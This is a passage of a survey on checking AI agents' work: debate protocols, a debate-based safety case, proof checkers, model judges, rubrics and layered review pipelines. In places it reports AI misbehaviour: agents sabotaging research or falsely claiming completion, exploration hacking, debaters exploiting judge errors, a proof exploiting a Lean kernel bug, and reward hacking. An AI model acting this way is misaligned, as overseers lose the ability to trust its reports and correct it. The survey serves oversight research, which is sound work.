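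The same reply also works against an honest argument. If all 100 subclaims are true, the challenger can still say that one is false, and again each of its estimates is only one percentage point off. The protocol therefore accepts only arguments that satisfy a stability condition. If each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) is a fixed number. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 100. If a majority of studies decides whether a drug works, and two thirds of them find that it does, ρ is only 4.

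An honest defender can always win with a stable argument. The points at stake are multiplied by ρ each round, so when a dishonest challenger's estimates are finally checked against the truth, the defender gains more than it has lost so far. Requiring stability makes the protocol less useful, because a correct argument is rejected if the defender can't find a stable way to split it up. It doesn't make the protocol less safe, because the challenger can still win against incorrect arguments, even unstable ones.

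The guarantee against dishonest defenders holds on average over many questions, so it allows failures on some of them. The challenger's winning strategy depends on the defender's strategy and can take a lot of computing. The bound in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The first version of the paper also defined stability in a way that led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.

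### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that has carried out a social science research project. The agent made a statistical assumption and defends it by saying that most published papers on the subject support it. Everyone agrees that this would justify the assumption if it were true.

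Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the assumption. If the claim of a majority is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If the challenger picks one of the 66 at random, the chance of picking one the defender is wrong about is at least 17 in 66, or about one in four. The same reasoning works for any number of papers when the defender claims two thirds, because the defender must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers, and 1/6 divided by 2/3 is 1/4. The challenger needs to understand how the papers support the conclusion, but doesn't need to know which papers the defender is wrong about.

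If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake overturns the majority, and a random check might have only a one in 50 chance of finding that mistake. The rules let the challenger show that the argument is too sensitive to a single mistake, and the defender loses without anyone checking a paper. Li and colleagues think this restriction is reasonable for questions that depend on imprecise human judgements.

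Whether a paper supports the assumption may also be hard to judge, so the defender may have to split that question too. With three levels and 99 subclaims at each split, a complete check would cover 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom level. If a debate has a one in four chance of following a mistake at each level, it follows the mistake to the bottom with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Catching a false claim with 99% probability takes about 293 independent debates, less than 1/3,000 of the number of questions in a complete check.

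The savings depend on how the argument is structured. If a conclusion needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 99 and sampling is no better than checking everything. Long mathematical proofs and chains of legal reasoning often have this form. In the agent's research paper, the claim that a new method outperforms others on most datasets could be quite robust, while the claim that no test data leaked into training could be false because of one line of code.

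This protocol gives a guarantee for each question separately, unlike prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. If an argument has d levels and even the best way of splitting it up has a sensitivity of ρ at each level, finding a flaw reliably requires a number of judgements proportional to ρ^d. With a ρ of 4, three levels and an error rate of 10%, at least 52 judgements are needed.

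This number includes judgements the challenger predicts for itself, so it fits the earlier result that a single human judgement can be enough. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human's work in this example to one question, but the debaters would still have to work through all 970,299 questions at the bottom.

The lower bound implies that better rules alone will not solve the problem with sensitive arguments. Researchers would have to find more robust arguments for the same conclusions or use some knowledge of how human judgement works. In classical results on proofs, being able to read the code of the procedure being checked helps a great deal. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement this way, but they leave open whether some weaker kind of knowledge would help.

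### How much the judge has to read

A single human judgement can still take a long time if the judge has to read a lot first. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts every bit, or yes-or-no entry, that the judge reads from the question and the debate. It finds that for any problem an efficient debate can settle, this count needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length.

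The method is another form of cross-examination. The defender writes out the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and the challenger names one step as wrong. If there are m steps, the judge reads log₂ m bits to identify the challenged step, plus three more for its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits.

If the answer to a question can depend on any of a million entries, the judge needs to read at least about 20 bits. The judge must be able to reach every entry, and a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach only about a million different entries. Letting the judge choose at random reduces the number needed by at most about three.

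Brown-Cohen and his co-authors say that about 20 readings are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. Their theorem is a little weaker, because the number also depends on the length of the calculation that the judge would otherwise have to do. For a calculation of a trillion steps, their method needs 43 readings, though the difference hardly matters in practice. A bigger limitation is that the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the wrong step. The paper leaves open whether the count stays this low for debaters with realistic computing power, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect. A person would probably also need some context to understand the disputed step, which the count doesn't include.

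### One system instead of two

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. A developer can match their abilities by running two copies of the same model, but this doesn't make either of them honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proposes doing without the second system. It builds on interactive proofs, in which a powerful, untrusted system answers questions from a much weaker checker. The checker asks questions that the system is very unlikely to answer consistently if its claim is false.

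For precisely defined calculations, one such system is enough to prove anything in PSPACE. The known proofs rely on the details of the calculation, so they fail when some of its steps depend on a black box, such as human judgement or the web. This limitation was one of the original reasons for using two debaters.

Chen and colleagues show that one system can still be enough if the result is robust, meaning that it doesn't change when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. The system first sends a checksum, a short code calculated from the complete list of questions it asked and answers it received, which makes the list hard to alter later. It then proves that its result follows from the list. The checker picks a few entries at random, puts the same questions to a person and compares the answers. The checker will probably notice if the system falsified many answers, and the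 result is still correct if it falsified only a few.

In their most efficient version, the number of human judgements is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of wrong answers that the result can tolerate. If that fraction is 1%, the checker needs on the order of 100 judgements, however long the calculation is. This version is secure only against a system with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by rewording questions or by taking the majority answer from several people, which uses more human time.

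A second method works for black boxes with a simple algebraic form and needs only one query. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no obvious reason to think human judgement can be.

No method of this kind can work for every calculation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which uses a calculation whose result depends on every one of many random answers. The checker would have to verify all of them, just as the challenger would have to check all 50 papers behind a bare majority. Doing without the second debater therefore doesn't remove the problem of sensitive arguments. It also requires a complete description of the calculation at the start, which open-ended research projects rarely have, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go.

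### What must hold besides the theorems

The theorems show that honest strategies can win under certain rules, but not that training will produce systems that use these strategies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, runs for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper.

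The argument has four main claims. First, the developer must show that training has made the agent good at the debate game, so that neither side could do noticeably better with another strategy. The main worry is exploration hacking, where a model might avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them, for example to keep people from learning about them. One possible test is to train the challenger further while keeping the defender fixed. If the defender's score hardly falls, that is evidence it was not holding back during training. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, which they call a major gap.

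The second claim is that systems that play the game well give correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. The theorems help most with this claim, but they don't fully support it. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, so it needs stable arguments. A defender could also use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last small question would miss it. Some of what good researchers know may not fit into step-by-step arguments. Finally, the human judgements have to be reliable. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones would not, and debaters could learn to exploit them. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

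The third claim is that the agent stays as accurate in use as it was in training. The proposed method is to keep holding debates about its work and training it on the results. If the agent met new kinds of task, or had behaved well only during training, it would then face the same pressure to be correct as before.

The fourth claim is that the setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain. The company resets the data centre regularly and uses a finished paper only if it passes several separate debates. The agent also works only on research questions that don't involve value judgements. Buhl and colleagues argue that under these conditions a few errors could not cause a disaster, although they don't think anyone could yet make a strong safety case along these lines. The argument would fail where a single mistake could do great harm, because retraining the agent afterwards would come too late.

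## The case for automated checks

A developer can run an automated check on everything an agent produces, often within seconds, and the check applies the same standard to every item. Human review, by contrast, takes expert time for each item, and a debate still needs a judge.

An automated check costs little even when a large language model performs it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges in the spring of 2026. The most expensive cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, so it could read a 20,000-token research paper for about 10 cents. The study collected about 541,000 verdicts in five weeks. At one minute per verdict, a person working full time would have needed more than four years.

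With automated checks, overseers also don't have to rely on an agent's own report that it has finished. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 runs in which four models worked on 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work in all its runs but, according to an outside check, solved the task in only 44% of them.

Automated checks are either exact or learned. Exact checks, such as type checkers, test suites and proof checkers, establish whether work has a precisely stated property. Learned checks, such as reward models and models used as judges, use patterns in their training data to estimate how good the work is, and they can repeatedly make the same kind of mistake.

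### What an exact check establishes

A type checker reads a program without running it and rejects operations that make no sense, such as multiplying a date by a person's name. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with those the test author specified, so it checks the program's behavior only on those inputs.

A proof checker can verify a claim that covers infinitely many cases. In Lean, a user states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof, often with the help of automated tools. These tools can be complicated, but they must produce a complete derivation. A small program called the kernel checks each step against Lean's rules of logic and the theorems already in its libraries, so good prose and a confident tone don't affect the result.

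The Lean manual recommends extra precautions for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, because the code might be written to mislead the user. A person writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in isolation, checks it with Lean's kernel, and confirms that it proves the theorem in that file.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a mistake in the kernel, and they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report with a small example. According to the release note from Lean (2026), comparator would not have stopped such a proof. An independent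 checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several more independent kernels, since disagreements between them can expose bugs that each would miss alone.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), the proof checker Lean eases this bottleneck. Once a theorem is in Lean's shared library, anyone can build on it without understanding its proof, because Lean checks that they apply it correctly. A human reviewer's verdict is harder to reuse, since the next reader has to trust the reviewer or check the work again.

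### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A well-known theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (An interval of numbers is compact if it is finite and includes its endpoints.) *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three attempts to state this in Lean:

1. The faithful version says that a non-empty compact set contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y.
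2. The second version leaves out "non-empty". It is false, because an empty set contains no such point.
3. The third version amounts to saying that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large. This is always true, because x can be y itself.

The third version would hold even for the function f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has no maximum. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of this version. Someone who saw only the theorem's name and the word "verified" would think the proof established something it does not. The difference between the property a check certifies and the property people wanted is called the specification gap.

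False statements like the second version do less damage, because no proof of them will pass the check. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives another example, Fermat's Last Theorem stated for natural numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes the statement. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous, and so are statements with contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved.

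Faulty formal statements are common even in benchmarks for AI systems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers on five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 statements in total. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings. Many may be duplicates or harmless, but for 398 the checkers produced a formal certificate that the statement was faulty. Many of the other warnings came from Lean's conventions for arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2 divided by 0 is also 0.

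A mathematician who knows Lean can quickly spot the mistake in the Fermat example, but some statements are very long. A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The proof's success is the best evidence that the statement is right.

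Using a model to translate the mathematics introduces new errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. The system was less reliable on incorrect steps, which most need checking. Experts found that it had changed the meaning of 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and Lean could not process the step as written. The system then corrected the slip to produce valid code, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

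Software has the same gap. Suppose the agent writes code that divides customer records into training and test data, and a test confirms that no record appears in both. The test passes, but some customers have several records, so the same person can appear in both sets, and the accuracy in the agent's paper comes out too high. A programmer could easily test for shared customers, but would first have to realise that they matter, which takes much the same knowledge as spotting the problem in a review.

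Once an expert has written a good test for shared customers, it works on every later version of the code and on other projects with similar data. This saves less work in mathematics, where each new theorem needs a new statement that somebody has to read.

### How learned checks reach a verdict

A reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings in RLHF, gives each piece of work a numerical score. A model used as a judge is typically an ordinary language model that reads the work, grading instructions and sometimes a correct solution, and writes a verdict.

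Step-by-step scorers rate each step of a solution instead of the whole. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2023 mathematics project that trained a model on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. The model solved 78% of a set of competition problems, substantially more than a model trained only on final answers. It remains unclear how well this works in medicine or law, where reasoning doesn't divide as neatly into right and wrong steps.

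A learned check is useful only if people can tell when to believe its scores. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) identify two properties that matter, calibration and sharpness. If a check is calibrated, 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are correct. If it is sharp, most of its scores are close to 0 or 1. When 70% of an agent's answers are correct, a check that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

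### How closely model judges agree with experts

Percentages can make agreement look better than it is. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items. They agree on 85 passes and 5 failures, or 90% of the items. But two graders who each passed 90% of items at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

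A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Norman and colleagues measured both percentage agreement and κ on MT-Bench, in which experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers. The 21 judges agreed with the experts on 79–85% of pairs, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance alone does not explain it. If random verdicts matched a third of the time, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78. The percentages exclude pairs that the experts called a tie, while κ apparently includes them, so much of the gap may come from answers of nearly equal quality.

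The best judges did much better on questions with objectively correct answers. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 such questions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a κ of 0.88 and the weakest judge reached 0.27. A judge's rank on one test was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench. All the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so some might do better in normal use.

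Long proofs are harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to competition problems, and experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. Two experts' grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time, and the experts agreed more closely with each other than any of 20 models did with the experts' grades.

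Automated judges do much better when they have a correct solution to compare with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap models were as accurate as the strongest ones at passing or failing Olympiad proofs when they had a reference solution. In earlier work without reference solutions, cheap judges had been about 10% less accurate. Here too the check still requires expertise, but it comes from whoever wrote the solution. An agent working on an open question usually has no such solution to offer.

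Results for automated judging of research look better at first. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare ten pairs of finished AI-written research reports. A model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

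Matching experts who disagree this much is a low standard, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of the pairs. It is also weak evidence that the experts were right. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on every criterion except soundness, which was also the hardest for the experts. Soundness matters most to someone deciding whether to accept the agent's paper.

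How well an automated judge agrees with humans also depends on which humans set the standard. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) tested one model on summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. Its scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Experts can also disagree with each other for good reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) had 26 models and three trained examiners grade 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The models and examiners gave similar grades on the ten answers where the official rules settled the matter. On the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two, and no model reproduced that reading. A developer who chose the judge that agreed best with the majority would not learn that the rules were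 open to more than one reading.

### Biases that persist

Early AI judges tended to favor long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this bias in any of the 21 judges they tested, although they used only one set of instructions.

Some models' verdicts still depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders, Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no preference for either position, while the small model Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated a comparison, so it would have seemed very reliable in a test of consistency alone. Swapping the answers reveals this bias but requires twice as many verdicts.

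Judges also tend to favor their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, a question the researchers could settle by running the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as code from unrelated models. Such mistakes were rare, as 97% of its verdicts were right, but they show that clear criteria don't remove the bias. On medical conversations, where the criteria leave more room for judgement, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and judges from different families can still share other errors.

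Hiding the author's name does not solve the problem either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, even when the names were hidden. Showing the names made the bias about 8% smaller. The judges seem to favour the kind of answer they would give, whether or not they can identify it as their own.

The bias doesn't appear everywhere. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents respond to computer break-ins, found that none of its three judges noticeably favored its own model family. The judges' scores also agreed very closely with those of a security expert (κ = 0.94). The expert and the judges used the same detailed list of criteria. Many researchers hope that such lists will allow automated checks of much less clear-cut work.

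### Can a list of criteria replace judgement?

Most work has some parts that an exact check can settle and others that it can't:

| Work | What an exact check can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended theorem |
| A program | Whether it gives the specified results on the tested inputs | Whether it works on other inputs and does what users need |
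| The agent's research paper | Whether the script reproduces the numbers and the citations exist | Whether the comparisons are fair and the conclusions follow |
| Medical advice in conversation | Whether the answer follows a fixed format | Whether the advice is right for this patient |

A rubric is meant to cover the last column with a list of specific criteria, each with a point value. A model judge decides which criteria the work meets, and a program adds up the points. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

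Supporters can point to gains in training. According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), one project that used rubric scores as rewards improved results on HealthBench by up to 31% compared with scoring answers on a simple scale. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so part of that gain may come from learning to satisfy rubrics. The project's 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that science test has definite answers.

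Some criteria in a rubric can be checked exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) assigns these to a program and leaves the rest to a model. The program may check only values taken from the answer, such as a piece of text or the position of an object in an image. Otherwise, a model could judge a description correct and record "true", and the program would only confirm that the record says "true". The check would look exact but depend entirely on the model's judgment.

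A rubric also needs sensible weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. A bad rubric awards five points each for the correct filename, a particular error figure and clear headings, but only one for recommending the freeze. A memo that met the first three criteria but made the wrong recommendation would get 15 of 16 points. A better rubric gives five points for the right recommendation with the right reason, three for the figure and one for the filename, so the same memo would get 4 of 9.

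Even a reasonable rubric can be a poor guide to whether the final result is right. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) scored agents' analyses of biological data with rubrics and also checked their final answers exactly. Of the analyses in the top tenth by rubric score, only 34.2% passed the exact check. Some of the failures may have been valid alternative analyses, but experts would have to review them to know.

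Developers often have models write the rubrics because experts are expensive. *ImpossibleRubrics* tested model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence could not answer. Some of the rubrics gave more points to an unsupported conclusion than to an honest response saying that the evidence was insufficient. Training against such a rubric would reward the model for making things up, in addition to the wider problem of reward hacking.

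Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that current methods can check only explicit knowledge, such as a claim with a source, while much of an AI system's ability lies in judgement that nobody has written down. They propose recording the system's reasoning as separate claims, each with evidence and limits, so that people can inspect a claim once and others can reuse the result. But they also explain that much expert knowledge remains unwritten because writing it down takes more effort than people think it is worth, and their proposal would have to overcome the same problem.

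A rubric for the agent's paper could include a check that the older methods were tuned as much as the new one, since experienced reviewers know to look for that. It would probably not include a check for whether a date column revealed which tables the agent had altered. A broader criterion, such as "the test data give no hint of the answer", would cover the date column, but the judge would have to find the leak without more specific guidance.

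## The case for combining them in layers

The three kinds of check have different weaknesses. Automated checks cover every item but can miss what nobody thought to specify. Debate works only if the debaters can find the point that matters. Experts can notice unforeseen faults, but only in the few papers they have time to read. The argument for a layered pipeline is that checks that take little effort should clear the easy items, leaving experts more time for the rest.

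For the agent's research paper, a script would first rerun the code and look up the citations. If it found no problem, two AI systems would debate whether the agent had tuned the older methods as carefully as its own. A specialist would open the data only if the debate didn't settle the question, or if the paper was important enough for a full review anyway.

This saves time only if the faster checks can identify the difficult items and the slower check does better on them. Both conditions held for Jain and colleagues, whose AI fact-checker passed its least confident verdicts to people. Its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and where its accuracy dropped, the human raters' accuracy dropped less. People took over wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Raising that cutoff to about 0.74 sent them more sentences, but the combination no longer beat the AI alone, because people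 were replacing AI verdicts that were better than their own.

### Who proposes layers, and in what form

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* proposes three tiers of oversight: automated checks of consistency, formatting and basic statistics; human inspection of samples and flagged items; and full review where the stakes are high. The agent must also stop for review when it moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis, when its confidence falls below a chosen level, after a certain number of experiments or computing hours, and when its results look unusual. An agent with a long record of verified work in a field gets lighter checks. The scheme has no debate tier, and the paper acknowledges that tiers could become bureaucratic bottlenecks. It also argues that if people can't trust AI-written science without checking it, they can't trust an AI checker without checking that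 too, so the chain has to end with human judgement.

In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) describes a ladder of three methods for economic theory and tries all three on one open problem, how to discourage students and teachers from distorting grades. On the lowest rung, one model writes a proof under strict rules and checks its own work. On the next, a model from another company tries to refute the proof, and a person decides which objections are sound. On the top rung, a team of agents divides up the project, marks every gap in its proofs, and needs a reviewer's approval for each part.

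The refuting model exposed three false claims. One was that a scheme for paying teachers would balance its budget, which is impossible. In the team project, the reviewer rejected a method for eliciting honest grades because a teacher who always reported the same value would score better than an honest one. The refuting model also raised many false alarms, so Koren treats each objection as "a lead, not a verdict". The proof from the lowest rung looked the most finished but had been checked the least, so a pipeline that escalated whatever looked rough would have escalated the wrong work.

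Koren recommends four checks for claims that other results depend on, ordered from least to most effort: the proof-writing rules, an attempted refutation by another model, a numerical test, and a reviewer's verdict. A claim that fails an early check doesn't go on to the later ones. The evidence comes from one person working on one problem, and Koren warns that the mathematics in the paper is unverified. It shows that this sequence of checks can catch errors, but not how often it does.

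*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks five checks from most to least objective: exact tests with a known right output, rule checkers, tests in the field (which are reliable but slow), a model judge, and a person's approval. Approval comes last because the paper treats it as supervision rather than a check. Agents can run unattended where the top two levels apply. This order makes sense for code, but it would be a poor guide to checking the agent's paper, because no exact test can settle whether the paper's comparisons are fair.

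*Grading the Graders* (2026) bases the strength of a check on two factors: how serious an unnoticed error would be, and whether anyone can state the desired property precisely enough for a program to test it. When errors would be serious, the framework requires a strong automated check if the property can be stated that precisely, and otherwise calls for human review and a label that tells users about the remaining risk. Developers should also decide in advance what happens to an item outside the range a check was built for. Unless the check marks its result as uncertain or escalates the item, users may assume the item was approved.

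Putting a person at the top of the pipeline isn't enough either. Jarmak describes reviewers who see too little of the work, arrive too late, have no practical way to check it, or lack the authority to stop it. Automated monitoring should direct reviewers to the cases that need human review and leave the final decision to a named person.

### Checking every item at every layer

Developers can arrange the same three checks in two ways, which differ greatly in cost and in the errors they let through. The simpler way is to run every check on every item and reject any item that fails even one.

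Suppose 1,000 items arrive, of which 200 are bad. With invented miss rates, the automated check passes 50% of bad items, debate 40% and an expert 30%. A bad item gets through only if all three checks miss it. If the misses are independent, the rates multiply:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

So 12 of the 200 bad items pass, compared with 60 if the expert worked alone. More bad items pass when the checks tend to miss the same ones. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) simulated four automated verifiers that each missed 76% of errors. If their misses had been independent, 33% of errors would have gone undetected, but 40% did.

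False rejections also add up. If each layer wrongly rejects 5% of the good items that reach it, the pipeline loses 114 of the 800 good ones. The early checks also save the expert little reading. Most items are good and most good items pass those checks, so the expert still has to read about 760 of the 1,000.

Koren's four gates follow this arrangement. It suits a theorem that a whole paper depends on, because a mistake would be worse than a few extra hours of checking. An organisation with thousands of items to check and only a handful of specialists needs a different arrangement.

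### Escalating only the doubtful items

Alternatively, each layer can settle the clear items and pass on only the uncertain ones. Suppose an automated check costs $0.05 per item, a debate $2 and an expert review $150. The automated check settles 700 of the 1,000 items and sends 300 to debate. Debate settles 240 of those and sends 60 to an expert. The expert also audits a random 5% of the 940 items settled by the first two layers, which is 47 items.

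| Check | Items | Price per item | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 1,000 | $0.05 | $50 |
| Debate | 300 | $2 | $600 |
| Expert review of escalated items | 60 | $150 | $9,000 |
| Expert audit of other items | 47 | $150 | $7,050 |
| Total | | | $16,700 |

Expert review of everything would cost $150,000, about nine times as much as the pipeline. Almost all of the pipeline's cost is still expert time, and nearly half of that is for audits. Making the automated check ten times cheaper would save $45, while sending ten fewer items to the expert would save $1,500.

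The prices are invented, and only measurements from working pipelines can show whether real savings would be similar. The example also leaves out the cost of writing the tests and setting up the debates. It probably underestimates the cost of expert review too, because the 60 escalated items are harder than average. If each took twice as long, the total would rise to $25,700, which is still about a sixth of the cost of reviewing everything.

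Escalation has a weakness that the other arrangement lacks, because later layers don't review the items that the automated check settles. If the check wrongly accepts 20 bad items among the 700 it settles, all 20 get through, however good the debaters and the expert are. The miss rates no longer multiply, because most items go through only one check. The number of errors that get through depends largely on how confident the automated check must be before it settles an item.

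### Where to set the thresholds

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani and colleagues work out when a pipeline should rely on a weak check and when it should use a strong one. The weak check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The pipeline can then accept the answer, reject it, or call the strong check, which Kiyani and colleagues assume is always correct.

They prove that if the scores are calibrated, the best policy needs only two thresholds. It rejects everything below the lower one, accepts everything above the upper one, and escalates what lies between. The proof compares the expected costs of the three actions for a single answer, with the price of one strong check as the unit:

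- Calling the strong check costs 1.
- Accepting costs a × (1 − W), because the answer is wrong with probability 1 − W.
- Rejecting costs b × W, because the answer is right with probability W.

The best policy picks the action with the lowest expected loss for each answer, so its average loss per answer is the average of min{1, a(1 − W), bW}, where a is the loss from one false acceptance and b the loss from one false rejection. The developer chooses one weight for the share of bad answers that the pipeline accepts and another for the share of good answers that it rejects. Dividing the first weight by the proportion of answers that are bad gives a, and dividing the second by the proportion that are good gives b.

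Suppose 20% of answers are bad and the weights are 4 and 2. Then a = 4/0.2 = 20 and b = 2/0.8 = 2.5. A strong check has a loss of 1, so the pipeline accepts an answer when the loss from accepting it, 20 × (1 − W), is less than 1, which means W is above 0.95. It rejects an answer when the loss from rejecting it, 2.5 × W, is less than 1, which means W is below 0.4. It escalates answers that score in between to the strong check. For an answer that scores 0.7, the loss would be 6 from accepting, 1.75 from rejecting and 1 from the strong check.

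If the strong check is an expert review costing $150, these weights imply that a false acceptance costs $3,000 and a false rejection $375. A developer who disagrees with those figures should change the weights. If a false acceptance cost $150,000, as much as 1,000 expert reviews, the upper threshold would rise to 0.999, and nearly every promising item would go to the expert. Either high stakes or doubt about an item can therefore send it to the expert. When mistakes cost little, the thresholds can cross, and the best policy is then never to call the expert.

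Calibration alone doesn't save expert time. If every answer scored 0.8, the pipeline would escalate them all, so the scores also need to be sharp, meaning mostly close to 0 or 1. Suppose instead that of 1,000 answers, 750 score 0.98, 100 score 0.5 and 150 score 0.1. Only the 100 that score 0.5 go to the expert. The pipeline accepts 15 bad answers and rejects 15 good ones. If we count the harm from those errors as an equivalent number of expert reviews and add the 100 actual reviews, the total is about 438, compared with 1,000 if every answer were escalated.

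### Adjusting the thresholds as work arrives

Real scores are rarely calibrated, and the mix of work changes over time. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that doesn't assume they are calibrated. The developer sets a target for each kind of error, such as accepting at most 5% of bad answers. The algorithm starts with two thresholds and adjusts them whenever the strong check returns a verdict.

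The pipeline always calls the strong check when an answer scores between the two thresholds. Outside them, it usually uses the weak check's result, but calls the strong check on a small random share of answers, say 10%. If one of these random checks finds a bad answer above the upper threshold, that threshold moves up. If the strong check finds a bad answer between the thresholds, the upper threshold moves down a little, because the pipeline may be using the strong check more than necessary. With a step size of 0.01, the move up is 0.095 and the move down is 0.0005. The move up is so large partly because the random checks catch only about one in ten false acceptances. The movements balance when 5% of bad answers score above the upper threshold. The lower threshold works the same way for good answers.

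Without the random checks, the algorithm would get no feedback on the answers it accepts outright. If the upper threshold drifted too low, the pipeline would accept many bad answers without receiving any verdicts that could correct the threshold.

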